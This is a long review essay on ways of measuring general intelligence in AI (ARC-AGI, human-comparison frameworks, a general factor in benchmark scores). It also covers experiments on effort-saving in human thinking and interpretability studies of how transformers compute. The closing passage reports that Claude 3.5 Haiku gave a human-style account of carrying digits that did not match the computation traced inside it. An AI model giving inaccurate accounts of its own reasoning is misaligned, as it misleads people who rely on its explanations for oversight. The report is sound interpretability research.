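Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that general intelligence requires competence in every essential ability, and that the arithmetic mean of ability scores therefore exaggerates progress. The paper's measure combines a range of averages, from the arithmetic mean to the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even more than they do the geometric mean. On this measure, GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%.

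A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces it with a tiny positive number. GPT-5's geometric mean is then 16%, but this depends on the number chosen. A number a million times smaller would give 4%, and one ten thousand times larger would give 40%. The 24% also depends on this choice.

The choice of rule also affects which improvements matter. If GPT-5's score for storing memories had risen from 0% to 30% and nothing else had changed, its arithmetic mean would have risen from 57% to 60%, but its geometric mean would have risen from 0% to 54%. A developer who wanted to raise the geometric mean would therefore work almost entirely on memory.

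Whether that would be sensible depends on how far other abilities can make up for the missing one. Developers get around poor long-term memory by giving a model a very long text to work from, such as all the code for a program. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they use a lot of computing power and fail when a task needs weeks of accumulated experience. They compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest part. They also warn that their total score could mislead, because a system with 90% overall and no long-term memory would in effect have amnesia, so they recommend publishing the score for each ability as well.

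Amnesia is a reason for caution about the geometric mean. Henry Molaison lost almost all his ability to form new conscious memories after brain surgery in 1953, yet two years later he scored 112 on an intelligence test, where the average is 100. He needed other people's care for the rest of his life, but few would say he had no intelligence. A geometric mean of zero is therefore more useful as a warning that a system will fail at some jobs than as a measure of its intelligence.

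### Comparing systems with a sample of people

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) presents a Google DeepMind framework that uses people as its point of comparison. Shane Legg, one of the researchers behind it, had earlier helped define intelligence without any reference to people in *Universal Intelligence*. The framework lists eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions (such as planning and resisting impulses). Two further faculties, problem solving and social cognition, combine these. The framework has no overall score.

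To evaluate a system, researchers first give it many tasks for each faculty, using questions that developers have never seen. They then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults who have completed secondary school. Finally, they work out what percentage of those adults the system outperforms on each faculty.

Burnell and colleagues suggest that a system above the human median on all ten faculties would probably do well in many real situations. Few people would meet that standard. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all ten. If every pair had a correlation of 0.5 and the scores followed a normal distribution, one person in 11 would be. Such a system would be more evenly capable than most of the people in the comparison.

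The framework measures what a system can do, whatever method it uses. It treats a model and its built-in tools as one system, since companies often don't disclose how the parts fit together. Burnell and colleagues admit that this is a little like saying that a calculator makes a person more intelligent. They recommend measuring response speed separately from the ten faculties, because it depends partly on hardware. A slow system and a fast one could therefore have identical profiles. Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, base a tenth of their total score on speed.

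So far this is mostly a plan, and the example profiles describe hypothetical systems. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five faculties where existing tests have the largest gaps: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

### Whether AI scores share a general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. He explained this with a general factor, which he called *g*. Researchers measure how dominant such a factor is by finding the single combination of test scores that accounts for the most variation between people. That combination typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation.

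David Krakauer, who had earlier defined intelligence as making hard problems easy, applied the same method to language models in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026). He collected the scores of 39 models on 14 benchmarks, the standard tests AI researchers use. Nineteen of the models had scores on the same five benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, programming, science and two levels of mathematics. One factor accounted for 90% of the variation in those scores.

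If every pair of five tests has the same correlation r, the factor's share of the variance is (1 + 4r)/5. The 40% to 60% found in humans requires a correlation of only 0.25 to 0.5, while a share of 90% requires 0.875. With a correlation that high, the models that were good at programming were nearly always good at science too.

Much of this pattern probably comes from mixing old and new models. If psychologists tested children aged 5 to 18 together, almost every score would rise with age, and a large general factor would appear even if the abilities had little to do with one another in children of the same age. Krakauer recognises this problem, and adds that the models learned from overlapping data and that companies try to improve their scores on known benchmarks. He also cites a larger study of 591 models by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac, in which the general factor accounted for 66%. Ilić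 and Gignac concluded that the scores reflect achievement, meaning acquired knowledge and skill, more than intelligence.

Krakauer then divided the models by release date and repeated the analysis with four benchmarks. The factor accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven from the following six months, and 64% among four from September 2024 onwards. He suggests that models trained to reason at length improved at mathematics without a matching gain in recall, so the two abilities became less correlated. This is plausible, but four models are too few to confirm it, because even random scores for four models on four tests would often produce a factor that accounts for more than half of the variation.

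A general factor also doesn't measure how capable any one system is, because it describes differences within a group. Even a group of very weak models could have one. Finding one doesn't show that a single mechanism causes the scores, and psychologists still dispute whether that is true of humans.

### Passing as human and answering easy questions

Turing's game uses conversation instead of a set of ability tests, and recent language models do well at it. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, describes a three-way version played by 284 people. Each interrogator messaged a person and a machine simultaneously for five minutes, then decided which was the person. When GPT-4.5 was instructed to play a shy young person who used internet slang, interrogators picked it over the real person 73% of the time.

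Without those instructions, GPT-4.5's rate fell to 36%. GPT-4o, which also didn't have them, scored 21%, about the same as the 1960s program ELIZA at 23%. GPT-4o had far wider knowledge and skills than ELIZA, so the test was clearly measuring something else. Turing had predicted that average interrogators would one day identify the machine correctly no more than 70% of the time after five minutes. GPT-4.5 met that standard even at 36%, because interrogators still identified it correctly only 64% of the time. But five minutes of small talk is a much weaker test than the unlimited questioning Block had in mind.

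Systems that pass as human can still fail questions that most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) collects 544 such questions in groups of four related versions. In one question, the system looks at a picture of coffee mugs and counts those in the foreground that aren't steaming. In another, it names the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

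The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also measured how often a model was right on every version of a question across repeated attempts, and the same five averaged 86%. Some drop was inevitable, because if each answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, four answers would all be correct 89% of the time and 16 answers only 61%. But this stricter score is more useful to a company that wants to leave a system unsupervised.

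Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with pictures than with text. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) found a similar weakness in 8,573 failures on a test of visual intuition. Just over half came from misperceiving the picture, 41% from failing to infer something the picture did not show, and only 5% from faulty abstract reasoning.

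Kelly and colleagues started each group of questions from one that at least one of five earlier models had failed, and reviewers had to agree that a failure by a leading model would look absurd. The scores therefore show that models still make such mistakes, but not how often they fail at easy tasks in general.

### Learning new skills efficiently

All these tests measure skills a system already has. François Chollet objected in 2019 that developers can produce high skill with enough training data, so high scores need not show intelligence. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it knew beforehand and how much practice it had. If two systems start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at chess, one after a hundred games and the other after a million, the first is more intelligent by this definition.

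Chollet also created a test, ARC-AGI. In its first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles are meant to need only basic ideas that people acquire early in life, such as counting and recognising objects. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), each puzzle in the second version was solved by at least two of the members of the public who tried it, out of ten at most. This shows that ordinary people can solve the puzzles, though not that any one person can solve them all.

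The best entry in the 2025 competition on the second version of the ARC test scored 24%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best entry a year later scored 91.25% and that three other teams also passed 85%. Entries had to run offline.

The third version, from March 2026, consists of games with no instructions and no stated goal. The player has to work out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the organisers score each level by dividing the number of actions a person needed by the number the AI needed and squaring the result. If the person took 10 actions, an AI that took 20 gets 25%, and one that took 100 gets 1%. An AI that needs fewer actions than the person gets no extra credit. The person used for comparison is the second best of ten first-time players.

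Scores rose quickly:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard set-up | Set-up that keeps the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | – | 100% |

The two columns for GPT-6 Astra differ because of the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. In the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it selects to carry forward, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The other harness also preserves OpenAI's hidden record of the model's reasoning between moves. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the other harness even with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than in the standard harness at maximum effort.

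An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar problem. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes most of the improvement to letting the model retain its reasoning and summarise older material. The low scores therefore partly reflected forgetting, and a person who lost their train of thought after every move would also do badly.

In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts the use of general settings available to every customer, but distinguishes them from software written for the benchmark. Scores achieved with such software can partly reflect the programmer's intelligence. With a harness built by hand for one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

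Practice before the test is a harder problem, because the score counts actions during a game but not earlier training, although Chollet's definition requires both. Claude Opus 5 was the first Anthropic model developed after the format became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that it improved far less on Witness, a private set of similar puzzles. It stated the hidden rules of one Witness game with common mechanics before its first move, but did worse than its predecessor on another that combined rules in a less familiar way. We would expect these results if Anthropic had trained it on many games of this kind, but they don't prove that Anthropic did.

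Even so, such rapid improvement is strong evidence of progress. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports that Chollet said in April that a rapid rise in scores would mean real progress towards AGI. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra then needed about half as many actions per level as people did. The organisers caution that even a perfect score would not prove that a system is generally intelligent, because the games are closed and predictable in ways the real world isn't.

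Chollet's definition belongs partly to each family. Like a shortcut definition, it rewards efficiency, and ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* states that intelligence includes solving problems efficiently. But it counts the experience saved, whereas Achille and Soatto count the time saved after learning. Neither measure includes all the resources used. In ARC-AGI-3, a model can compute between moves for as long as its budget allows without losing points, and Legg and Hutter's formula doesn't penalise computation either. Astra's run in the standard harness cost about $26,000. The human-centred part is the choice of puzzles that people can solve and the use of a person's number of actions as the standard for full marks.

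### One species as the standard

One objection to these tests is that they reward resemblance to humans. Hendrycks and colleagues give 3 points for a natural, responsive voice and 2 for deduction, so a system with a robotic voice could lose more points than one that could not draw a logical conclusion. Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind and graduated from Radcliffe College in 1904, would have lost most of the 20 points for visual and auditory processing.

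Choosing tasks that people find easy and machines find hard also guarantees that people score well. A test designer could instead choose tasks that are easy for machines and hard for people, such as adding a thousand numbers in a tenth of a second or reciting the contents of a whole library. People would then have the jagged profile, with a critical weakness in working memory.

Hendrycks and colleagues reply that people are "the only existing example of general intelligence", so any test has to start from them. Burnell and colleagues also use people as a reference point, but they think it likely that some human faculties will be irrelevant to AI and that AI will have processes people lack. There is no agreed alternative to the human standard. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia said in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said something similar, but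 neither specified a test. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared GPT-6 Astra with many proposed tests and concluded that none is generally accepted.

The reply justifies starting with people, but not treating every human ability as essential. Although a single example can show that a certain combination of abilities is enough for general intelligence, it can't show which of them another kind of mind could do without. To find that out, researchers would need to look at systems that lack one of the abilities and see what else they can still do, as doctors did with Molaison.

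How much this matters depends on what the test is for. Human abilities are a reasonable standard for an employer who wants to know whether an AI can take over a person's duties, but not for someone who wants to compare an octopus, a person and an AI. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, points out that DeepMind's earlier levels of AGI, Hendrycks and colleagues' profile and Chollet's learning efficiency measure three different quantities, so they can give conflicting results for the same system without any of them being wrong.

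A human-level score also doesn't mean that people will find the system easy to understand. *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies* (2026) compared people with AI models that predict physical events in videos. The correlation between how difficult people and models found the clips was 0.38, so human difficulty explained only about 14% of the variation in difficulty for the models. On the clips that most people got wrong, people were right 31% of the time and one model, V-JEPA2, was right 50% of the time, which is close to guessing. Yet the models were often confident where people were unsure. People who relied on their own sense of which clips were hard would have predicted the models' failures poorly.

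## Experiments on how people save effort in thinking

Tests that use people as the standard mostly record what people can do, not how they do it. If people think largely by saving effort, definitions based on finding shortcuts and definitions based on human thinking are less opposed than they seem. For more than fifty years, psychologists have used sums, board games and mazes to test whether people think this way.

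### Three human limits

In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, the psychologist Tom Griffiths (2020) argues that human intelligence has its particular character because people have limited time, computation and communication. For each limit, he asks what the best way of thinking would be for someone who has it.

People have limited time, so it helps to learn from few examples. Someone who needed thousands of examples to recognise a tiger would die before seeing that many, and even a long human life lasts less than a million hours. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, learned from a quantity of text that would take more than 5,000 years to read aloud without a break. To learn from so much less, people must start with expectations, some of them inherited, that guide them towards the right answer. Because lifespan is limited, new information is also more valuable early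 in life, when there is more time left to use it. This may be why children explore more than adults.

People can't increase their brainpower when a problem gets harder, so they benefit from breaking problems into parts and reusing old solutions. For example, people solve a Rubik's Cube in stages, using memorised sequences of moves. Every scrambled cube can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, but these shortest solutions have too little in common for anyone to learn them. A machine with enough computing power can plan all the way to the end without using stages. Griffiths thinks this is why Go experts found some of AI systems' moves alien. The moves slightly improved the chance of winning much later, without serving any nearer goal that a person could identify.

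Limited communication favours language, teaching and the division of labour. People cannot copy what they know into another brain, so they have to put it into words or pictures. An AI system can pass on everything it has learned as a file, so it may never need to express its knowledge in the few simple ideas that Krakauer and colleagues consider a mark of intelligence.

As Griffiths acknowledges, all vertebrates have these limits. The limits therefore can't explain why people are more intelligent than fish, but they may explain why people and machines solve the same problem differently.

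### Counting the cost of thinking

The classical theory of rational choice tells people to take the action with the best expected result, however long it takes to work out which one that is. Resource-rational analysis, which Griffiths helped to develop, includes the cost of working it out. The best way of thinking is the one with the highest value of

expected result of the chosen action − cost of the thinking.

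Suppose a courier can take any of 100 routes to an address. Each route takes between 20 and 40 minutes, with every time in that range equally likely, and working out the time for one route takes half a minute. The courier wants to arrive as soon as possible, so a minute spent thinking counts the same as a minute spent driving.

| Method | Average thinking time (minutes) | Average driving time (minutes) | Total (minutes) |
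|---|---|---|---|
| Check one route and take it | 0.5 | 30.0 | 30.5 |
| Check five routes and take the fastest | 2.5 | 23.3 | 25.8 |
| Take the first route found that is under 24.5 minutes | 2.2 | 22.3 | 24.5 |
| Check all 100 routes and take the fastest | 50.0 | 20.2 | 70.2 |

The full calculation finds the fastest route but takes so long that it comes last overall. For a single trip, a rule of thumb that accepts the first good enough route works best. The best method depends on who is using it and how often. If the courier makes the same journey every day, the faster route has saved enough time by the 24th trip to make up for the full calculation. A computer that needed only a thousandth of a second per route should check all 100 even for a single trip.

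The courier's rule usually misses the fastest route, so it isn't a shortcut in the strict sense. Other simple rules lead to the same choice as a full calculation. Worden (2024), in *The Requirement for Cognition, in an Equation*, imagines an animal that has two possible actions and a single sense reading between 0 and 1. To calculate which action is better, the animal would have to add up the consequences of each one in every state the world might be in. But if the better action changes only at three readings, the animal can make the same choice by comparing its reading with those three numbers. Worden argues that such rules are enough only for simple choices, and that moving around in three-dimensional space requires an internal model of the surroundings.

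### Remembering instead of working out

Children learning arithmetic gradually replace calculation with memory. In 1972 Guy Groen and John Parkman timed six- and seven-year-olds as they added single-digit numbers. The times suggested that the children usually started from the larger number and counted up by the smaller one, solving 2 + 6 by counting "seven, eight". Each extra count took about 0.4 seconds. Adults took only about 0.02 seconds longer for each unit added to the smaller number, which is too fast for counting and suggests that they mostly remembered the answers.

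Robert Siegler later asked children how they had worked out each sum. He found that the same child would count for some sums and remember the answers to others, and that older children remembered more answers. Counting up from the larger number is a shortcut compared with counting everything from one. Remembering the answer replaces the counting with a small lookup table.

Chess players store patterns in a similar way. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) tested a master, a good club player and a beginner. Each saw a position from a real game for five seconds and then tried to rebuild it on an empty board. For middle-game positions, with 24 to 26 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly, the club player eight and the beginner four. When the researchers put the pieces on random squares, the master did no better than the others, so he did not simply have a better memory. All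 three did worse with the random positions than the beginner had done with real ones.

Chase and Simon concluded that the master saw familiar groups of pieces, which they called chunks. Someone who can hold only about five things in mind can remember more than 20 pieces if each of the five is a group of four or five. The timing supported their conclusion, because players put down several related pieces in quick succession, then paused for two seconds or more before the next group. Later researchers have estimated that a master knows about 50,000 chunks.

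With only three players, the experiment could easily have missed a small difference on random positions. Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, combined results from 28 groups of chess players, musicians, programmers and others. They found a correlation of 0.41 between expertise and memory for scrambled material, or 0.29 after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. This fits the theory, because a few familiar chunks appear by chance even in a random position.

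The psychologist Adriaan de Groot had found earlier that chess masters consider about as many moves as weaker players do, but better ones. Chase and Simon thought that recognising chunks helps masters play well, as well as remember positions, because it brings good moves to mind and so they waste less time on bad ones. On this account, a master resembles the person using Levesque's pamphlet for addition, who combines a table with a method.

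### Looking further ahead

Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, found that experts search more than other players, at least in a game simpler than chess. This contrasts with De Groot's finding, which suggests that they do not. In the simpler game, two players take turns placing pieces on a board of four rows and nine columns, and the first to get four in a row wins. The researchers wrote a program that searches through possible moves, then adjusted it until it chose moves as each person did. They used the adjusted program to estimate how many moves ahead the person had looked.

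Thirty people practised the game over five sessions. Their estimated planning depth rose from about five moves to about six, and their playing strength rose by 90 points on the Elo scale used in chess, enough to score about 63% against an opponent at their starting level. The researchers attributed 36 of the points to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking less. Planning depth also increased among 1,000 people who played the game on a phone app.

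The exact depths depend on the program. A version that stopped searching once its choice was unlikely to change gave lower estimates, though these also rose with practice. People probably plan the later moves only loosely.

Practice also made the players faster, so they weren't planning further ahead just by taking longer. Experienced players were also better at remembering the patterns that matter in the game. Van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that experienced players recognise these patterns more quickly and so have time to consider more positions, which would make recognition and search compatible explanations of expertise.

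In a separate experiment, players with 20 seconds per move planned further ahead than players with five seconds. They played no better, because they also overlooked more.

Beginners seem to plan much less. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2026), Collins, Zhang and colleagues tested more than 1,000 people on 121 board games, nearly all new to the players. They compared people with a program that looks only one step ahead and chooses moves that help its own side or block the opponent. When 302 people played some of these games for the first time, this program predicted their moves better than a program that looked about five steps ahead. The one-step program also examined roughly 1/500 as many positions.

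Another 238 people judged how fair the games would be without playing them. Their answers varied roughly as much as they would if each person had imagined about six quick games. The judgements were also fairly accurate, accounting for 62% of the variation in results under perfect play across the 78 games for which the researchers could estimate those results. But all the games were variations on noughts and crosses, so even the beginners had some relevant experience.

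### Leaving things out

Another way to save effort is to simplify the problem before solving it. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, asked 161 people to find their way through 12 mazes on a screen. Each maze had seven obstacles that changed from one maze to the next. The researchers predicted that people would form a mental picture containing only some of the obstacles, and calculated the best picture from

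value of a picture = usefulness of the plan it leads to − number of obstacles in it.

Every step through the maze loses one point, so an obstacle is worth including in the picture only if noticing it saves more than one step. After each maze, people rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. They were generally more aware of obstacles in the best picture than of those left out.

To test whether people had simply noticed whatever was near their path, Ho and colleagues designed mazes in which some obstacles lay far from the best route but affected which route was best. People tended to remember these obstacles too. In two further experiments, new participants either looked at the same patterns without planning a route or followed a trail that someone else had planned. These participants' memories could not fully explain the planners' results.

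To find the best picture, the researchers' program made a plan for every combination of the seven obstacles, or 128 plans for a single maze. Ho and colleagues did not claim that people do this. Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, point out that finding the best picture this way would take more work than planning with all the obstacles. They propose that people start with an almost empty picture and imagine moving along a route. When an obstacle blocks the next step, people add it to the picture and change the plan, and they gradually forget obstacles they no longer need.

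Chen and colleagues tested both accounts on the earlier data. In two experiments, people had uncovered hidden obstacles by moving a mouse over them. The step-by-step account had correlations of 0.88 and 0.95 with what people uncovered, compared with 0.65 and 0.74 for the account based on the best picture. On a memory test, the two accounts did almost equally well.

A new experiment distinguished the best-picture account from the step-by-step account more clearly. People predicted which of five sections of the floor a ball would land in after falling through a set of obstacles. The ball would hit some obstacles that didn't affect where it landed. The best picture would leave these out, but someone imagining the fall step by step would imagine the ball hitting them. People remembered these obstacles well, as the step-by-step account predicts. That account's predictions had a correlation of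 0.84 with people's memory, compared with −0.65 for the best-picture account.

People therefore seem to use a simplification that is good enough and takes little effort to find, much as the courier does. The evidence comes from still pictures with one moving object and a few obstacles, so it may not apply to a busy street.

### When rules of thumb fail

Saving effort can also lead people to wrong answers. In 1983 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda, who had studied philosophy and cared about social justice. They asked people whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second, which cannot be more likely because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. People seemed to judge how well each option fitted the description instead of how probable it was. In machine learning terms,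 they relied on a superficial cue.

Kahneman and Tversky treated such errors as departures from rational thought. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer objected that they were judging people by the wrong standard. He argued that simple rules often work well in the situations people meet. Far fewer people make the mistake about Linda when they are asked how many of 100 such women are bank tellers and how many are feminist bank tellers.

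Griffiths defends some errors as a fair price for limited thinking. In the talk *Humans* (2019), Griffiths takes the example of people who overestimate the risk of a shark attack. Suppose someone judges a risky action by imagining a few possible outcomes. If they imagine each outcome as often as it really happens, they may miss a rare disaster altogether. With one bullet in a six-chamber revolver, they would have to imagine 38 pulls of the trigger to be 99.9% sure of including the fatal one. (Griffiths gives a figure of about 51, which corresponds to 99.99%.)

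Someone deciding whether to play Russian roulette is safer imagining outcomes in proportion to their probability multiplied by how much they matter, rather than by probability alone. If death matters 1,000 times as much as surviving the game, the fatal outcome has a weight of 1,000 × 1/6 and the harmless one a weight of 1 × 5/6. The person will then imagine the fatal outcome first 99.5% of the time. The same habit makes rare disasters such as shark attacks seem more common than they are. Griffiths accepts this bias because it lets people make reasonable decisions after imagining only a few outcomes.

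This defence works better for the shark example than for the Linda problem. Estimating a small risk accurately takes a lot of information, whereas comparing bank tellers with feminist bank tellers takes one step of logic. A defender could reply that noticing that the logic applies takes effort, or that people took "likely" to mean "plausible". But if researchers can always add another hidden source of effort, they can make almost any mistake look rational. The defence is convincing only if they specify in advance what takes effort, and then predict the mistakes. The maze experiments came close to this because Ho and colleagues registered their predictions beforehand, but another account later fitted much of the same data better.

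Not every bad choice comes from limited thinking. The political scientist Robert Axelrod pointed out to Griffiths that people eat too much sugar and fat even though they know it is bad for them. Griffiths agreed that his theory does not cover all such behaviour.

The dispute affects how to help people reason better. If people make mistakes because they reason carelessly, telling them to think harder may help. If they are already using their limited resources well, Griffiths expects this to fail and recommends changing their surroundings instead. Axelrod suggested giving people better methods, such as calculus for thinking about rates of change. Gigerenzer's version of the Linda question makes the correct answer easier to see without requiring people to become more logical.

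### Different limits, different shortcuts

These experiments suggest that the two kinds of definition partly overlap. People rely on recognition, simplify and stop early because it saves work, so a definition based on human thinking includes much of the idea of finding shortcuts. But it also includes habits that make sense only given a human brain and lifespan.

Comparing how much work people and machines save is hard because a human step is not the same as a machine step. Griffiths estimates that Kasparov could consider about three moves a second when he played Deep Blue, which examined about 200 million positions a second. Those figures make Kasparov look vastly more efficient. The physicist Neil Gershenfeld objected that each of Kasparov's three moves involved an enormous amount of recognition, so counting moves greatly understates the work his brain did. Energy is a fairer measure, and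 Kasparov was still far more efficient, since a brain uses about as much power as a light bulb.

Griffiths describes machines without human limits as having "a different flavor of intelligence", suited to different problems. A machine might find shortcuts as well as any person without needing stages, simple pictures or ideas it could explain in a sentence. People could easily misunderstand such a machine by asking what they would have done in its place.

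Machines that share human limits may think more like people. Griffiths gives the example of a space probe that has little power, must act without waiting for instructions and can send only short messages home. It would benefit from learning from few examples, breaking its tasks into parts and reporting its findings briefly. A data centre has much looser limits, but its electricity and time still cost money, so its owners also have some reason to economise.

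## Experiments on how AI models reach their answers

Researchers can record every number inside an AI model, change some of those numbers and see how the answer changes, which they can't do with a person. They have used this access to test whether trained models skip steps and whether models reach their answers as people do.

### Ten levels instead of 1,024 steps

Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers, often a few dozen. Each layer processes all the input symbols at once, then passes its results to the next. The model goes through the stack once for each word, or piece of a word, that it produces. A model with 12 layers therefore can't carry out 1,000 operations one after another in a single pass. Yet such models can solve problems that seem to need long chains of steps.

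Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) showed how this is possible in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*. They studied systems that have a fixed number of possible states and update their state by a fixed rule with each new input. A simple example is a light switch that a 1 flips and a 0 leaves alone. Whether the light has changed at the end depends on the parity of the bits, meaning whether the number of 1s is odd or even. For 1,024 bits, the direct method follows the switch through 1,024 steps. The alternative is to find the parity of each pair of bits, then combine the 512 results in pairs in the same way, and so on until one result remains. This takes 10 levels, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

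Pairing takes 1,023 combinations, about as much work as the direct method. It is faster only because a transformer can do all the combinations on one level at the same time. Pairing is therefore much more efficient under a definition of intelligence that counts time, but almost no more efficient under one that counts total computation.

The method also works when the order of the inputs matters, as with the moves of a Rubik's Cube. Any two successive moves combine into a single rearrangement, which can be computed without knowing what the cube looked like beforehand. Liu and colleagues proved that a transformer can simulate T steps of any system with a finite number of states, using a number of layers proportional to log T. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) cites a later proof that some problems of this kind need about that many layers. It adds that the proof is about which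 solutions can exist, not which ones a model can learn.

Parity has an even shorter solution, in which a single layer adds up the 1s and checks whether the total is odd. A lookup table of every possible sequence would also need very few layers, but for 100 bits it would have about 10³⁰ rows. Liu and colleagues excluded such tables by limiting how fast the network's size could grow with sequence length.

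To find out what models learn in practice, they trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 such systems, using random sequences of 100 inputs. No model saw more than a million sequences, so none could have memorised the answers. For every system, the best model was right more than 99% of the time on new sequences. Those figures come from the best of 20 training runs. Training was unstable, and some runs lost accuracy they had already gained.

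### Shortcuts with gaps

The new sequences resembled those in training. In the parity task, each bit was equally likely to be 0 or 1, so nearly every sequence of 100 bits contained between 35 and 65 1s. When Liu and colleagues made 1s much rarer or much more common, accuracy fell. They suspected that the models counted the 1s and then recalled whether that count was odd. Accuracy was lower for counts that had been rare in training, which supported this explanation. Only about one random sequence in a billion has at most 20 1s or at least 80, so a model trained on a million sequences has probably had no chance to learn whether 20 is odd or even. Accuracy also dropped sharply on sequences longer than those in training.

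Counting is a true shortcut for anyone who can tell which numbers are odd. If a model can do this only for counts it has encountered, its method falls somewhere between a shortcut and a superficial cue. The general method is sound, but the model identifies odd numbers with a small lookup table that is missing some counts, which an ordinary test would rarely include.

*Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) describes a similar gap in arithmetic. A small transformer had learned to add five-digit numbers but failed on sums such as 77,778 + 22,222, where a carry passes through every column. Only about one in 20,000 random sums has a carry like that.

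Models can also learn different methods for the same task. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) describes small transformers that learned to sort lists. Those that did all the sorting in one layer failed on lists longer than the ones in training, while those that divided the work between two layers could succeed.

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, examined the internal activity of language models to see how the models solved a task like the shell game, in which someone shuffles cups and the player has to say where each one ended up. They trained the models on sequences of 100 shuffles of three or five objects. Most people would follow the objects from one shuffle to the next. To test whether the models did this, they ran a model on two sequences that differed only in the first shuffle, copied some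 of its internal activity from one run into the other, and checked whether the answer changed. They also trained simple programs to read the final order of the objects from the activity in each layer.

They found no sign that any model followed the objects step by step. Some models combined neighbouring shuffles, then combined the results, much as in Liu and colleagues' proof. Others first worked out whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half the possible orders, and then chose among the rest by combining shuffles in a similar way.

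Both kinds of model were almost perfect on sequences up to roughly the training length, but their accuracy fell steeply on longer ones. The models that began with odd and even generally failed at shorter lengths. Which method a model learned depended on its design and its earlier training, and sometimes only on the order of the training examples. Li and colleagues could also push models towards either method by giving them a suitable task first. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) calls it an open question when training favours shortcuts based on a problem's algebra over step-by-step or pairwise methods. So finding out how one model solves a problem doesn't establish how another model with the same design and score solves it.

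### How a language model adds 36 and 59

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model released in 2024, adds 36 and 59. They approximated the model's computations with "features", patterns of activity that respond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 9. Then they worked out which features influenced which others.

The model used two paths in parallel. One estimated the size of the answer. In it, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 led to a feature for sums near 92. The other dealt only with the last digits, and a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" led to one for answers ending in 5. The only number close to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. Neither path carried a 1 from the units to the tens.

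Like most adults, the model had memorised the sums of single digits. People also make rough estimates, but those who learned the school method normally use them to check an answer rather than to produce it. Levesque would accept an odd-looking procedure as addition if it broke the numbers into parts and combined the results. He also wanted the procedure to work for longer numbers with little change, and a trace of one two-digit sum can't show that.

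The feature for adding 6 and 9 also became active in texts that were not about arithmetic. One was a table of astronomical observations, where the model had to predict the minute when a measurement ended. Another was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so a volume's year is 1959 plus its number, or 1995 for volume 36. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

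Krakauer and colleagues wanted evidence that models contain compact components with many uses, and this is one such component. A model may still have the "massive complexity" they objected to, since it could reuse small components but combine them in very complicated ways.

The researchers then asked Claude how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is how people add. But when they traced the sum in that conversation, they found the same two paths as before. They explain the mismatch by saying that the model learned to add using whatever produced correct answers during training, but learned to explain addition from explanations written by people.

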